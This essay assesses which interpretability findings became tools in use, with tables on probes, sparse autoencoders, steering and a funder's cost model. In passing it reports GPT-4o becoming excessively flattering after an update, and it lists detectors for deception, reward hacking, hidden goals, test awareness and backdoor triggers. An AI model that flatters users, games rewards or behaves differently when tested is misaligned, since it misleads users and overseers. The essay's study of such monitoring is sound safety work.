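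Potts's oldest example holds up well. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a way to project a network's activations back onto the input image, and applied it to the leading image classifier of the time. They saw that the first layer mostly detected very fine and very coarse patterns and missed those in between. The second layer contained artefacts caused by sampling the image too sparsely. So they reduced the first layer's filters from 11 to 7 pixels across and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4. The share of images for which a single network's top five guesses didn't include the correct label fell from 18.2% to 16.5%.

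Each change Zeiler and Fergus made follows from something they saw in their visualizations, which is evidence that the changes depended on the interpretability work. Someone could have found the same settings by trial and error, but probably later. Guided backpropagation, which builds on their method, failed the 2018 sanity checks, but a picture that explains a single decision poorly can still reveal a design fault.

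Potts is only partly right that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, for which he names H3 and Based. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, so a model that has read "Harry Potter" is likely to continue a later "Harry" with "Potter". Anthropic researchers described them in 2021 and 2022. State space models are a family of language models that replace most or all attention with something that takes less computation on long texts.

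The discovery of induction heads did contribute to H3. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a small artificial task modelled on induction heads to find out what earlier state space models couldn't do, then designed H3 to do it. But they also used a second task, associative recall, in which a model has to look up the value paired with a key. Neural network researchers had been using such tasks for years before anyone named induction heads. The Based architecture came from a study mainly about recall in real text. Without the discovery of induction heads, H3 would perhaps have appeared a little later, and Based might have looked much the same.

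Register tokens came from a similar diagnosis. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed that some image models had abnormally large activations on patches of empty background, and concluded that the models were using those patches as scratch space. They gave the models a few extra tokens, called registers, to use instead, which removed these artefacts and improved performance on tasks such as outlining objects.

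An example outside Potts's list is closer to science. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in the activations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, that represented ideas missing from human games. They used these directions to choose positions for four top grandmasters to study, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind. The study had no control group, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is still a rare case of people learning something from a network's internals that they couldn't get from existing books.

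Potts is much less positive about safety, and wrote in August 2025 that there was still no success story. Potts's example was an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it through what Potts calls "free-form analysis", and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, all without examining a circuit, as far as is publicly known.

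Potts defines interpretability more broadly for capability than for safety. Potts counts informal analysis of how networks behave when listing improvements to models, but doesn't count the informal analysis of GPT-4o when assessing safety. Under a single definition, either the capability list would shrink or safety would gain at least one success. The probes that Google deployed a few months later also weaken the claim that interpretability has had no safety successes, but not Potts's point that most safety gains up to then had come from outside interpretability.

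### What could still become a safety tool

| Work | Origin | Highest known level | What would show a safety use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Goal-directed | 0 | People find planted flaws more often with maps than with example pictures alone |
| DARPA-funded tool for poisoned classifiers | Goal-directed | 1 | A developer uses it to find a real hidden trigger before release |
| Contrast-consistent search | Goal-directed | 1 | A version recovers known answers despite prominent distractions, without labels |
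| Indirect-object and similar circuits | Exploratory | 0 | A circuit predicts a harmful failure that ordinary tests missed |
| Feature visualisation | Exploratory | 0 | Auditors of an image model learn more from it than from real photographs |
| Most neurons are readable as they are (Cammarata) | Exploratory | 0 | Auditors who read neurons find a hidden goal as often as those with other tools |

The table leaves out sparse autoencoders because their uses in audits and in Rakuten's filter already count as safety uses. It also leaves out DARPA's programme as a whole, since a programme can produce several findings with different outcomes.

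Contrast-consistent search probably has the most valuable aim of the six. If it worked, people could check a model's answers to questions they can't answer themselves. A successor would need a way to distinguish what the model represents as true from what a character in the prompt, such as Alice, thinks, and the formula alone can't provide one.

Cammarata's claim is the easiest to test. Anthropic's auditing game has a public version, with a model whose hidden goal is known. Researchers could give one group of AI agents the model's neurons, a second group a sparse autoencoder trained on general text, and a third only the ability to talk to the model. If the first group found the goal clearly more often than the third, the claim would move to level 1, whether or not the theory about superposition is correct.

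## Whether a project's purpose predicted its usefulness

The table lists 25 of the findings described so far, including failures as well as successes, so that we can compare how often each kind of project led to something a developer now uses. We classified the findings ourselves, and nobody else has checked our classifications. A reader who disagrees with a row can change it and redo the sums.

As before, level 1 is an experiment, level 2 is use on a real model, and level 3 is use in a product. A dash means the finding has no known use at level 2 or above, so there is no delay to measure and no tool that could have depended on it.

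| Finding | Year | Origin | Level | Years to use | Would the tool exist without it? | Advantage over a simple rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifiers can read activations | 2016 | Exploratory | 3 | About 9 | Yes, at about the same time | Yes, on cost |
| Circuits, later circuit tracing | 2020 | Exploratory | 2 | About 6 | Yes | Not shown |
| Sparse autoencoders find nameable features | 2023 | Exploratory | 2 | About 2 | Yes, but with less monitoring of training | None in the replayed auditing game |
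| Causal tracing of facts | 2022 | Exploratory | 1 | – | – | None for choosing a layer |
| Refusal depends largely on one direction | 2024 | Exploratory | 1 | – | – | Not shown |
| Feature visualisation | From 2013 | Exploratory | 0 | – | – | No, photographs worked better |
| Indirect-object and similar circuits | 2022 | Exploratory | 0 | – | – | Not shown |
| Better ways to combine token scores | 2025 | Goal-directed | 3 | About 1 | Yes, but in a worse form | Yes, on cost and long inputs |
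| Autoencoder probes for personal data | 2025 | Goal-directed | 3 | Under 1 | Yes, using a fine-tuned text model | Not shown |
| Natural language autoencoders | 2026 | Goal-directed | 2 | Under 1 | Yes, but in a worse form | Yes, if the auditor lacks the training data |
| Tool for spotting poisoned classifiers | 2020 | Goal-directed | 1 | – | – | Yes, in one test |
| Contrast-consistent search | 2022 | Goal-directed | 1 | – | – | Small and unreliable |
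| Unlearning by changing activations (CUT, RMU) | 2024 | Goal-directed | At least 1 | – | – | Filtering resists retraining better |
| Circuit breakers | 2024 | Goal-directed | At least 1 | – | – | Disputed |
| Unlearning with autoencoder features | 2024 | Goal-directed | 1 | – | – | No |
| Deception probes | 2025 | Goal-directed | 1 | – | – | Hard to measure |
| Persona vectors | 2025 | Goal-directed | 1 | – | – | Not shown |
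| Concept ablation fine-tuning | 2025 | Goal-directed | 1 | – | – | Not shown |
| Reward-hacking probes | 2026 | Goal-directed | 1 | – | – | Caught cases that a text monitor missed |
| Saliency maps | From 2013 | Goal-directed | 0 | – | – | Not shown |
| Adding a direction steers a language model | 2023 | Mixed | 2 | About 2 | Yes, at about the same time | Prompting is better for adding concepts |
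| Suppressing awareness of tests | 2025 | Mixed | 2 | Under 1 | Yes, at about the same time | Not shown |
| "Toxic persona" feature | 2025 | Mixed | 1 | – | – | Not shown |
| Assistant Axis | 2026 | Mixed | 1 | – | – | Not shown |
| Neurons show how models hide knowledge | 2026 | Mixed | 1 | – | – | Explains failures that other tests detect |

The table leaves out Nick Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable as they are, because Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. Including it would add one more unused exploratory finding.

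The levels also don't show how much a developer relies on a finding. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* described an investigation of the model's internals in September 2025, and the company was still doing such investigations a year later. But the main section on them shrank from about 20 pages in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 to about four in the September card for Fable 5.1, and both cards count as level 2. The section may have shrunk because the work had become routine or because the auditors found it less useful.

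### The simple count

If success means reaching at least level 2, exploratory work comes out ahead.

| Origin | Used on a real model | No known use | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Goal-directed | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Mixed | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Fisher's exact test measures how surprising a gap like this would be if purpose made no difference. Excluding the mixed cases leaves 20 findings, seven exploratory and 13 goal-directed. Six of the 20 were successes, and three of those were exploratory. If purpose made no difference, any six findings would be equally likely to be the successes. There are 38,760 possible sets of six, and 10,010 of them (26%) contain exactly three exploratory findings. The test adds the probability of that split to the probabilities of all other splits that are no more likely, which gives a p-value of 0.61. Chance alone would therefore produce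 a split at least this unusual about six times in ten, so the gap is no evidence that purpose matters.

Recoding the mixed findings doesn't change this. If they all count as exploratory, the rates are 5 of 12 (42%) for exploratory findings and 3 of 13 (23%) for goal-directed ones, with a p-value of 0.41. If they all count as goal-directed, the rates are 3 of 7 (43%) and 5 of 18 (28%), with a p-value of 0.64.

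Other reasonable choices shrink the gap or remove it. Developers may have used CUT, RMU or circuit breakers without saying so. If they used both kinds of method, the goal-directed rate would rise to 5 of 13, or 38%. If we count only findings that made a tool arrive sooner or work better, one exploratory success remains (sparse autoencoders) and two goal-directed ones (the better ways to combine token scores, and natural language autoencoders), for rates of 14% and 15%. Counting only products gives the same two rates.

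A test on 20 cases could easily miss a real difference of this size. If the true rates were 43% and 23%, we would need roughly 90 findings of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test also assumes that the findings are independent, which they aren't. Two of the three exploratory successes came from Chris Olah's line of research, and Anthropic used both in its audits.

### Correcting for effort

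The 43% is probably too high, because we built the table by starting from working tools and then adding some well-known failures. Most exploratory papers are neither, so the table leaves them out. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how much exploratory work there was.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, has the most detailed figures on effort. It divides the field into research agendas, estimates the number of full-time staff on each, and lists their outputs for the year. We sorted the agendas by purpose ourselves, leaving out four interpretability agendas that were hard to place, such as tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

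| Sorted as | Agendas | Staff in 2025 | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly exploratory | Reverse engineering, sparse coding, causal abstractions, learning dynamics, structure of representations | 180–430 | 107 |
| Mostly goal-directed | Monitoring concepts, activation engineering, deception detectors, extracting hidden knowledge, pragmatic interpretability | 130–350 | 49 |

The midpoints of the staff estimates add up to 305 exploratory researchers and 240 goal-directed ones. If both groups produce findings at the same rate, and our 13 goal-directed findings are a fair sample, the table should include about 17 exploratory findings (13 × 305/240) instead of seven. The exploratory success rate would then be three out of 17, or 18%, which is below the goal-directed rate of 23%.

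Using outputs instead of staff gives 13 × 107/49, or about 28 exploratory findings, and a success rate of 11%. At the extremes of the staff ranges, the exploratory rate could be as low as 7% or as high as 45%. The effort correction can therefore reverse the result of the simple count or barely change it, depending on which staff estimate we believe.

These estimates are poor. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. A reader from an organisation covered by the review complained that the titles of all three outputs listed for the organisation seemed to be invented, although the links were correct. That entry wasn't about interpretability, but the reader didn't know how many others had the same problem. Some papers also appear under more than one agenda.

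The review's midpoints for all 14 interpretability agendas add up to about 660 people, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work in all of technical AI safety, which includes interpretability. The review may have counted people twice or included more academics. Both estimates also describe 2025, while the findings in our table go back more than a decade.

### Correcting for time

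The exploratory findings in the table have had much longer to be useful. Six of the seven date from 2023 or earlier, compared with three of the 13 goal-directed ones. Comparing the two groups therefore largely means comparing old research with new.

One way to correct for this is to add up the years from each finding's publication to its first use, or to the present if nobody has used it. We count the two oldest findings from 2015, where our search begins. The three exploratory findings that were used took 9, 6 and 2 years, and the four unused ones add 21, for a total of 38. The goal-directed findings that were used took about one year in all, and the ten unused ones add 30, for a total of 31. Exploratory work therefore had one first use for every 13 of these years, and goal-directed work had one for every 10.

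Even this small difference depends on when we start counting. In 2016, there was no chatbot misuse for Alain and Bengio's probes to detect. Counting from 2023 for the probes would take seven years off the exploratory total and make the two rates the same. But we would then have to make similar allowances for other findings, and it isn't obvious where to stop.

The two kinds of work differ more clearly in speed. Every exploratory success took longer to be applied to a real model than any goal-directed one. With three of each, chance would produce a separation this clean one time in ten. Part of the difference also comes from how the work is classified, because goal-directed researchers often make a finding while building the tool that uses it, which leaves almost no delay.

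A count made in 2026 misses more of the exploratory successes because they take longer. If useful exploratory findings were equally likely to take 2, 6 or 9 years, as the three in the table did, only a third of the exploratory findings from 2022 that will eventually prove useful would have reached a real model by now. The true share could be lower, because we can't yet observe delays longer than about a decade.

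Much of the work is also recent. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical staff in the whole safety field has doubled from about 300 in 2022. Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 interpretability papers at two leading natural language processing conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023. The website Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that the safety field grows by around 20% a year. If interpretability had grown at that rate since 2015, nearly half of all the effort would have come from 2024 to 2026.

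### Correcting for chains

The counts so far treat each finding separately. But several tools needed an exploratory result and then a goal-directed project that made it work, so someone has to decide which of the two to credit. Five tools, or groups of tools, are at level 2 or above.

| Tool | Start of the chain | End of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitors at Google and Anthropic | Exploratory (probes) | Goal-directed |
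| Rakuten's filter for personal data | Exploratory (sparse autoencoders) | Goal-directed |
| Feature-based checks during Claude's training | Exploratory (sparse autoencoders) | Goal-directed |
| Steering against awareness of tests | Mixed | Mixed |
| Natural language autoencoders | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |

The same five tools can support either side, depending on which end of the chain gets the credit. If all the credit goes to the start, exploration accounts for three tools and goal-directed work for one, with one mixed. If it all goes to the end, goal-directed work accounts for four and exploration for none, again with one mixed. Splitting the credit for each tool equally between the two ends, and counting mixed work as half exploration and half goal-directed, gives two tools for exploration and three for goal-directed work.

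The misuse monitors depended on both early research and later engineering. Alain and Bengio had described plain linear probes, and Anthropic had tried them on sleeper agents in 2024. That work gave engineers a reason to try the method, but the early probes were not accurate enough for the monitors, and Google's team improved on them. In the comparison by Kramár and colleagues, a plain linear probe averaged over the whole text had a weighted error of 6.4% in a typical run, compared with 2.5% for the best design.

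Orgad and colleagues consider exploratory research essential to the field. They give the example of a 2021 study that described a model's feed-forward layers as a memory in which keys retrieve values. The study recommended no particular action, but it helped motivate later work on locating and editing facts. So far, this line of research has led only to experiments in safety, not to a safety tool.

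When a tool needs both a research finding and the work of turning it into a tool, a funder would learn more from knowing which is in short supply than from dividing the credit between them. The 2025 review lists 44 outputs for sparse coding but only three for pragmatic interpretability, one of which is the essay in which DeepMind's team announced its change of direction. This suggests a shortage of people turning findings into tools, but much of this work appears under other headings, such as monitoring, and companies don't publish all of it.

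### What else might predict use

A funder could look at more than a project's purpose, so we coded the same 25 findings for four other characteristics. For comparison, 3 of the 7 exploratory findings and 3 of the 13 goal-directed ones ended up serving AI safety.

| Possible predictor | Used, among findings that fit | Used, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The method is simple | 4 of 10 | 4 of 15 |
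| The researchers compared it early with a rival method | 4 of 12 | 4 of 13 |
| It came from a company that builds leading models | 5 of 9 | 3 of 16 |
| A developer had an urgent problem it could help with | 4 of 4 | 4 of 21 |

#### Simplicity

We called a method simple if it only requires recording activations and then fitting a small classifier or subtracting averages. Simple methods did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). Simplicity should still help. Orgad and colleagues point out that many interpretability methods require deep knowledge of model internals and specialised software, so outsiders rarely adopt them. This matters less for a leading laboratory, which can afford to train a sparse autoencoder.

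Simplicity may matter more for how widely people use a tool than for whether they use it at all. A monitor has to run on every request, and Kramár and colleagues note that having a comparably capable model read all the traffic could double the cost. An auditor who examines a few thousand transcripts can use a much slower method.

#### Access to leading models

Where the researchers worked predicted usefulness better than the project's purpose did. Of the findings from companies that build leading models, 56% were put to use, compared with 19% of the rest (p = 0.09). The difference is suggestive, but we tried several predictors, and one of them could easily look this strong by chance.

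Another possible explanation is that researchers at these companies have an advantage in reaching level 2, because they can work on closed models and their employers write the system cards that count as evidence. But access didn't guarantee use. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis both came from people working with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and neither has a known use on a real model.

The three successes from outside these companies are Alain and Bengio's probes, the first work on steering language models, and Rakuten's filter. The first two are simple enough for another team to rebuild from a paper. Goodfire built the third with Rakuten, which needed it. Outside researchers can probably make up for a lack of access by developing methods that are simple to rebuild or by working with a company that needs the result, though three cases are limited evidence.

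#### A developer with an urgent problem

The four findings in this group are the new probe designs, the filter for personal data, the suppression of test awareness, and natural language autoencoders. In each case, a developer had a specific need, such as a cheaper misuse monitor or a way to interpret audits before a release. All four were in use within about a year, while the other four successes took between two and nine years.

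A Fisher test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.006, but this is weak evidence because we know the problems were urgent mainly from developers' explanations of why they had used the tools. If Anthropic had abandoned natural language autoencoders, we might never have heard which problem they were meant to solve. To test this predictor properly, someone would have to list developers' urgent problems now and check in a few years which ones interpretability had helped to solve.

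A sponsor with a problem to solve isn't enough to make a project useful either. DARPA's explainability programme had such a sponsor, but its intended users did not have a particular system that needed a particular tool.

#### Early comparison with baselines

About a third of the findings reached use, whether or not the researchers had compared their method with others early on. This predictor was the hardest to code because some papers compare a method only with closely related ones, but reclassifying one or two cases would leave both rates near a third. Orgad and colleagues describe comparing interpretability methods only with one another as "grading on a curve".

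Comparisons are still worth funding because they can end a failing project sooner. Tests revealed the main flaw in contrast-consistent search within about a year, whereas researchers kept introducing new kinds of saliency map for much longer.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) gives another example, from work on hallucinations (a model's confident false statements). In models with more than 410 million weights, the model's confidence in its output detected errors at least as well as a probe did. Steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. The probe's remaining advantage is that it can flag a problem before the model has written anything, which could matter when someone might act on the answer immediately.

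Whether a probe is worth using therefore depends a lot on the alternative. For detecting hallucinations, the alternative takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes its confidence. For detecting misuse, the usual alternative is to run a second language model on every request, so a probe that looks redundant for hallucinations can save a company a great deal of money here. A funder could ask applicants which method they have to beat and what it costs to run, which is easier to check than why they became interested in the problem.

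### A funder's calculation

We can't determine the right mix of grants from the record, but we can work out how the right mix depends on the funder's assumptions. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of real success rates.

Suppose a goal-directed grant has a 20% chance of producing a tool, which comes into use after one year and is worth 1 unit per year of use. An exploratory grant has a 5% chance of success, about the share of promising medical findings that led to a licensed treatment in the study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues. A successful result is worth 10 units a year, because several tools can build on it, and is equally likely to come into use after 2, 6 or 9 years.

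Over five years, the goal-directed tool would be in use for four years, so its expected value is 0.20 × 1 × 4 = 0.8. The exploratory result would be in use for three years if it arrived after two years, and not at all otherwise, which averages one year of use. Its expected value is 0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5.

If every extra grant were as good as the last, the funder should put everything into the kind with the higher value. In practice, the best projects usually get money first and later ones are weaker. A simple way to represent this is to assume that four times as much money buys only twice as much value. If E is the value of exploratory work and G the value of goal-directed work, the best share for exploration is then:

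share = E² / (E² + G²)

For a five-year horizon, this is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.64), or 28%. The table shows the same calculation for other horizons and sizes of exploratory payoff.

| Horizon | Payoff of 5 a year | Payoff of 10 a year | Payoff of 20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 years | 9% | 28% | 61% |
| 15 years | 41% | 74% | 92% |
| Horizon at which exploration gets half | About 24 years | About 8.5 years | About 3.5 years |

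With a two-year horizon, exploration gets no money, however valuable its results would be, because even the fastest result arrives too late. With a 15-year horizon, it gets most of the money unless its results would have fairly little value. Two funders could therefore agree about every case in this history and still divide their money in opposite ways, because one expects the critical period for AI safety to come in two years and the other in 15.

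Rapid change in AI weakens the case for waiting. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that all of these tools become useless, perhaps because developers switch to a very different kind of model. With a payoff of 10 and a 15-year horizon, the exploratory share falls from 74% to about 51%. Leo Gao would object that deeper understanding is more likely than a specialised tool to survive such a switch. If so, exploratory work should face a lower risk, and its share would fall by less.

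The calculation also treats the two kinds of grant as separate, although most of the tools in use drew on both. A funder with a two-year horizon can spend nothing on exploration only because others have already paid for probes, steering and sparse autoencoders. If every funder did the same, they would eventually run out of findings to turn into tools. Exploratory results would also be worth much less than 10 units a year if nobody paid for the engineering that makes them useful. A funder should therefore look at what others already support before applying these percentages to its own budget.
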